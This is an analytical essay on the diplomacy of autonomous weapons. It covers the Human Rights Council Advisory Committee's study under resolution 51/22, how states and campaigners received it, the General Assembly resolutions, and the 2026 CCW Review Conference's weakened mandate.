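Supporters of a ban have another legal argument, which does not depend on how well the weapons perform. It rests on the Martens Clause, adopted at the Hague peace conference of 1899 and named after the Russian diplomat and lawyer Fyodor Martens. Under the clause, people in situations that no treaty covers are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that killing by machine offends the principles of humanity, because a machine feels no compassion, and the public conscience, because many people find the idea abhorrent.

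The Advisory Committee covered the dispute in three sentences. It reported that supporters of a ban think autonomous weapons could violate the clause but added, a little confusingly, that these supporters often treat the clause as a basis for regulation rather than prohibition. Some opponents of a ban doubt that the clause has legal force of its own. The Committee did not take a side. The Arabic version of the study wrongly places the clause in the 1899 convention on the peaceful settlement of disputes instead of the one on land warfare.

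The disagreement is about what the Martens Clause adds to existing law. On the strongest reading, a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is illegal even if it complies with every other rule. On the weakest, the clause only confirms that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology but did not use it to outlaw those weapons, which makes the strongest reading difficult to defend. Public conscience is also hard to measure, since survey answers depend on whether the question mentions lives the weapon might save. The clause gives states a good reason to negotiate new rules, but it is weak evidence that a ban already exists.

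### The other technologies

The Committee was firmest on technologies that alter soldiers' bodies and minds, such as drugs, implants and brain-computer interfaces. Soldiers may be unable to refuse them freely or to predict how they will be affected after leaving the service, and interrogators could use similar devices on prisoners. The Committee wanted a specific prohibition on coercive uses, and a prohibition or restrictions on other uses to prevent misuse. It could build on its 2024 report on neurotechnology, which may explain why it was more definite here than on autonomous weapons.

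In the study's section on policing and borders, the Committee noted that face recognition misidentifies Indigenous people and people of African descent more often, especially women, and that an error can lead to a wrongful arrest. Drones let the authorities follow individuals in public places, which can discourage people from attending protests. The Committee also noted growing interest in using autonomous weapons for border control and domestic policing, although most of the debate has concerned war. It saw this shift as a serious concern for the right to life, physical integrity and dignity.

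Other sections describe dangers without drawing much from human rights law. AI could help someone design a new pathogen, but the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits biological weapons whatever technology produced them. In nuclear command, AI could misread harmless activity as an attack and leave leaders too little time to check. The Committee also warned that armies could use AI to manipulate civilians' beliefs, and that high-powered lasers and microwaves could burn or blind people. For each danger, it listed the rights at stake, usually life, health, privacy and non-discrimination. Few governments would dispute these lists, which do not tell them what to change.

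### What the Committee recommended

In some recommendations, the Committee wrote that states or companies "must" act, and in others that they "should" act or only consider acting.

| Subject | Recommendation in the final report |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | States must rule out developing or deploying them unless they operate under meaningful human control. Clear and binding regulations must secure full compliance with international legal standards. |
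| Other high-risk technologies | States and international organisations should consider binding or other effective measures to prevent the development, deployment or use of technologies with a high risk of misuse or irreparable harm. Examples include mass surveillance that violates privacy, and biotechnology or neurotechnology that threatens physical or mental integrity. |
| National rules | States should urgently adopt strategies, policies and regulations, with robust weapon reviews and effective mechanisms for prevention and accountability. |
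| Impact assessments | States should assess the risks and human rights effects of all these technologies. Independent bodies must lead the assessments, and states should use the results, for example to suspend high-risk technologies. |
| International talks | States should take account of human rights law in all negotiations on the subject, especially in the UN Disarmament Commission. Discussions of autonomous weapons, including those in the CCW expert group, must cover it. |
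| Unequal capacity | States that can reduce the harm to poorer countries should share knowledge and technical help. |
| Companies | They should adopt measurable safeguards and counter the sector's secrecy through reporting and independent verification. They must carry out human rights due diligence and assess AI models in advance. |

The Advisory Committee's main recommendation is a conditional prohibition, not a moratorium, which Heyns had called for in 2013, or a ban on all autonomous weapons. The Committee did not expressly call for a treaty, since "binding regulations" could mean international rules, national laws or both. It mentioned the UN Secretary-General's appeal for a treaty by 2026 in its analysis, but did not repeat the appeal or the deadline in its recommendations.

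Campaigners nevertheless gained "meaningful human control", the phrase the sponsors had given up in 2022. The Committee made it the condition for having these weapons, but did not provide the clarification Pakistan had asked for. It summarised others' proposals, such as limits on targets and on where a weapon may operate, and compulsory human supervision, without deciding which are necessary. An army that requires an officer to approve every strike could claim to follow the recommendation, but so could one that lets its commanders set an area and a time limit and leave the rest to the machine.

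The Committee treated the CCW as a forum to influence rather than abandon. It observed that human rights remained largely absent from the expert group's discussions and asked states to raise them there. It also singled out the Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body of all UN members that, like the CCW, works by consensus. If states followed this advice, they would take the Council's findings back to forums where any state that objects can keep them out of the conclusions.

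The Committee's recommendations did not include any action by the Human Rights Council itself. The Committee did not propose a special rapporteur, a further study or a regular debate, so the resolution's sponsors had no ready-made proposal to bring to the Council next.

### How states received it

India had objected throughout the drafting. In its *Statement by India at the 31st session* (February 2024), the Permanent Mission of India in Geneva praised the Committee as a "force multiplier" and then stated its reservations about this subject. It spoke on the study again in its *Statement by India at the 32nd session* (December 2024).

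The Council held its dialogue with the Advisory Committee on 25 September 2025. India only took note of the study. In *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025), published by the Permanent Mission of India in Geneva, India's delegate called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for the topic's scope and human control. The delegate argued that humanitarian law, not human rights law, governs the military use of these technologies and balances humanitarian needs against military necessity. The delegate added that the expert group and other processes were already dealing with the matter.

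India had a point about duplication, because the Committee's pages on human control largely summarise the expert group's debates. India's objection to the forum is weaker, because the Committee did not try to write weapons rules in the Council. It had also asked the expert group to consider human rights law, and India had resisted that there too. Sending the whole subject to the CCW would also leave out the study's material on police and border forces.

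UN Web TV's *27th Meeting* (2025) lists 20 states that spoke individually in the dialogue, along with the European Union and the African Group. Of the six states that had tabled the resolution, only Austria spoke. France and Poland, which had worried in 2022 about harm to the weapons talks, also spoke, as did Pakistan, Brazil, South Korea and China. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States did not, although Russia spoke in the general debate that followed. The United States had stopped taking part in the Council earlier that year. The dialogue covered all of the Committee's work, so some of the listed states may not have addressed the study.

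The study was one of 95 reports that the Council considered at the session, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 60th session of the Human Rights Council*. The Council adopted no follow-up resolution on military technologies. It adopted a statement by its president on the Advisory Committee, taking note of the reports of two Committee sessions and of two proposals for new research (UN Geneva, 2025).

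The Committee then turned to other subjects. At its February 2026 meeting, its first after the study, drafting groups worked on online gender-based violence and on AI in public administration, according to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Draft programme of work* (2026). The Council had assigned these topics in 2024, before it received the military study, so they were not a response to it. The Council was due to receive a study on disinformation at its first session of 2026, one on AI and governance at its second, and one on gender-based violence at its third. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) listed the third study on the programme for the Committee's dialogue of 24 September. Those sessions appear to have produced no follow-up resolution on the military study, although the Council remains formally "seized of the matter" and any state can still propose one.

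## How campaigners used the Council, and where treaty talks went

Campaigners were quoting resolution 51/22 in another forum within a week. Stop Killer Robots (2022) called it "a positive step forward" in a statement on 13 October 2022 to the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The coalition highlighted its passages on keeping humans central, on discrimination and on unpredictable results. It then complained that the CCW's expert group had achieved nothing significant in its year's work. The statement was mainly about the need for a treaty and gave the resolution one paragraph.

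The coalition had prepared for the vote by holding an expert panel in September on autonomous weapons and human rights law. Reaching Critical Will, which advertised the panel, praised the resolution in almost the same words as the coalition, so the campaign had probably agreed on a shared message.

The coalition used the resolution again after the CCW's annual meeting in November 2022, where Russia once more had civil society groups removed from the room. *The story so far*, Stop Killer Robots' timeline of the campaign, says of that meeting: "While the CCW continues to fail, progress continues to develop elsewhere". It gives the Council's resolution and a joint statement by 70 states at the General Assembly as its two examples.

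In both cases the coalition cited the resolution as proof that other forums could act. It did not ask the Council to negotiate a treaty, and the idea that campaigners moved the issue there is a later interpretation. ARTICLE 19 came closest to supporting that idea when it wrote that the Council had "a key role", but it was referring to harm from military technology in general. ECNL, which works on civic freedoms, was at least as interested in who would be consulted. It welcomed the resolution together with two others, on neurotechnology and cyberbullying, partly because all three provided for civil society to take part.

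The campaign's interest seems to have faded after that. The coalition's timeline for 2025 includes a papal address and Alphabet's decision to drop its pledge not to use AI for weapons, but not the Advisory Committee's study.

### What the submissions asked for

Several groups, including the Dutch peace organisation PAX (2024) and Privacy International, sent the Advisory Committee their views while it was writing the study. Privacy International wanted more transparency, accountability and regulation. It was mainly concerned with data, because many of these technologies need large amounts of personal information. It also worried that private investors were financing military technology through partnerships with governments, which makes democratic oversight harder.

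The Committee took up much of what Privacy International wanted, including more transparency from companies. This does not show that the submission changed anyone's mind, since other groups make similar requests and the Committee had already worked on digital technologies. A specific request is a better test of influence. An alliance of national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor rights in each country, proposed a new special rapporteur, but the Committee did not adopt the proposal.

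The Stop Killer Robots campaign's standard demand is that states prohibit both autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. The Committee recommended only the first prohibition.

Campaigners could find the second in another report to the Council, from 2024, in which Morris Tidball-Binz, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended prohibiting all anti-personnel autonomous weapons and any that use face recognition. Tidball-Binz, who held the post Heyns had once held, did not need resolution 51/22 to write about the subject, and his report gave campaigners more on this point than the study did.

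### Which forum campaigners wanted for a treaty

In November 2022, a month after the Council adopted the resolution, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic published a report on where else states could negotiate. Common Dreams (2022) summarised its two options as a process outside the UN or one in the General Assembly, which had launched the negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The clinic had already put forward both options in 2021, and the Human Rights Council was again not among them. As evidence of growing support, Human Rights Watch cited the 70-state statement and a pledge by six robotics companies not to arm their general-purpose robots.

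The omission makes sense because the Council has no experience negotiating weapons treaties. It could instead offer a legal argument for campaigners to use in New York.

In May 2025, the General Assembly held its first consultations on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic handed out their new report there, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), and Stop Killer Robots built a side event around it with speakers from Amnesty International and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The report extends one from 2014, which covered the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. It adds peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy.

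The argument about the right to life starts from the strict standard for police, under which force must be necessary and proportionate, and killing must be a last resort. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would fail each part of this test because it would miss cues such as tone of voice, could not weigh one harm against another and could not talk a suspect into surrendering. The group also argues that a person facing an armed robot may panic, and the robot may mistake that panic for a threat. Human Rights Watch accepts that humanitarian law can supply the test in armed conflict.

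The other rights also concern people whom a weapon never attacks. Armed machines at a demonstration may deter people from attending. Developers may need mass surveillance to train a weapon that recognises people, which would violate privacy before anyone has used the weapon. Victims of an attack may have no remedy, for much the same reasons the Advisory Committee gave.

Human Rights Watch thinks a machine is unlikely ever to read people as well as a human does, but AI has improved too quickly for a legal case to depend on that forecast. The privacy argument applies to weapons that hunt people, but hardly at all to systems that shoot down rockets. Better technology would not weaken the dignity argument, which is that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. But only people who think the killer's understanding matters, as well as the death, will find that argument persuasive.

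Human Rights Watch also cited human rights when arguing about where to negotiate. It wanted negotiations with voting, clear deadlines and a place for civil society. After the May meeting, it said the General Assembly allowed a fuller discussion of human rights than the CCW. Campaigners were now making the argument for involving the Assembly that Austria had made for involving the Council.

### The General Assembly takes up the subject

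The Assembly's work on autonomous weapons began with the joint statement of October 2022. *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Kimball, 2022) reported that Austria led the statement and the United States joined it. A year later, states moved from statements to resolutions. They vote on disarmament texts first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | What the text did |
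|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | Asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Arranged consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | Warned of an arms race, escalation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups |

The full Assembly adopted the first text as resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It adopted the second as resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024, with 166 states in favour. Support remained high in autumn 2026, when 163 states backed the latest text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

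None of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations, so these majorities were less decisive than they look. In his 2024 report, the Secretary-General found "widespread concern" and warned that time was running out for preventive action. But by the coalition's account, a few military powers insisted on narrowing the scope of that year's resolution during drafting. Formal work on an instrument stayed in the CCW. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots still welcomed the New York talks as the first that would include all states.

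Ninety-six states took part in those talks on 12 and 13 May 2025, including at least two dozen that had never joined the CCW, but the talks were limited to discussion.

The Assembly also began a separate track on military AI with resolution 79/239 in December 2024 and continued it with resolution 80/58 a year later. Military AI includes software that advises commanders, so this track is closer to the broad subject of resolution 51/22 than the resolutions on autonomous weapons are. States no longer needed the Human Rights Council to discuss technologies other than weapons.

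### The weapons convention moves, slowly

The parties to the CCW had meanwhile started work on a text. In May 2023 the convention's expert group adopted a report that campaigners called hollow. But that November the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Everyone could agree to this because the last phrase left open whether the elements would end up in a treaty or in a voluntary declaration. The Dutch chair then produced a "rolling text", a draft revised from session to session.

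In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later the number had reached 76. Of these, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties, a majority that would have been enough under the Council's rules.

The group finished its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on cuts. The group removed references to ethics, references to the design and development of weapons, and requirements such as predictability and explainability. It also narrowed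 the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law.

The cuts on scope and design are the most relevant to resolution 51/22 because they went against the Advisory Committee's advice. Fourteen months after the study's date, the group adopted a text weaker on both points than its own drafts. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a good enough basis for negotiations.

The decision fell to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed a mandate to negotiate. Austria and Panama, the main sponsors of resolution 51/22, were still seeking a treaty through the CCW four years later. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries supported binding negotiations.

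Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
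| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Who objected to what is less certain than the result, because Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The Associated Press also reported, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that countries agreed to two more years of work on a possible accord but made no commitment to binding rules.

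Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Nakamitsu's view has some merit, since in 2021 the parties had told the group to elaborate "possible measures" and now they were telling it to elaborate an instrument. But that change took five years, a pace that is hard to defend, and any party can still block a binding protocol at the end.

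### Looking for the resolution's influence

If resolution 51/22 shaped the treaty effort, later texts should cite it, borrow its language or give more space to its arguments. The best evidence that it did is its citation in General Assembly resolution 79/62, which shows that the drafters knew of the Council's work and wanted other states to acknowledge it. But Austria led the work on both resolutions, so its diplomats were to some extent citing their own work.

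The borrowed language is harder to find. The Assembly's resolutions of 2023 and 2024 refer to concerns from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives", wording that closely follows the joint statement of October 2022 and does not name human rights separately. The idea that humans must stay in control of force appears in nearly all these texts, but it was common in the CCW long before the Council adopted a version of it.

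Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* includes a history of the diplomacy, which lists the Secretary-General, the Human Rights Committee, the General Assembly and special rapporteurs as having addressed human rights after Heyns, and leaves the details to an appendix. The list does not include the resolution or the Advisory Committee, and neither appears in the accounts of the 2026 talks by Human Rights Watch, Løvold and the Associated Press.

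Campaigners explained the Assembly's first resolution differently. Stop Killer Robots (2023) said it built on the 70-state statement and mentioned it alongside the joint appeal that Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had made that October. Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023) reports that the two leaders asked states to negotiate a treaty by 2026. Guterres had already set that date in July.

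The appeal's influence is easier to trace than that of the Council's resolution. Guterres and the Red Cross repeated the deadline at the New York consultations, and the Advisory Committee mentioned it in its study, so in this case the appeal influenced the Council. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports another joint call three months before the Review Conference. The deadline did not produce a treaty, but it gave diplomats a specific date to debate.

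Regional meetings also built support. In February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations at a conference in Costa Rica, another sponsor of the Council's resolution. Caribbean and West African states issued declarations over the next 14 months, and in April 2024 Austria hosted 144 states in Vienna. Costa Rica and Austria were evidently working through every forum open to them, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. This also suggests that the later texts came more from the campaign that produced the Council resolution than from the resolution itself.

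*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) offers another explanation, attributing the call for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. The Associated Press is more cautious, reporting activists' claims that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Either way, battlefield use makes the subject more urgent but no more a matter of human rights. It draws attention to the conduct of hostilities, where the CCW has the strongest claim to be the right forum.
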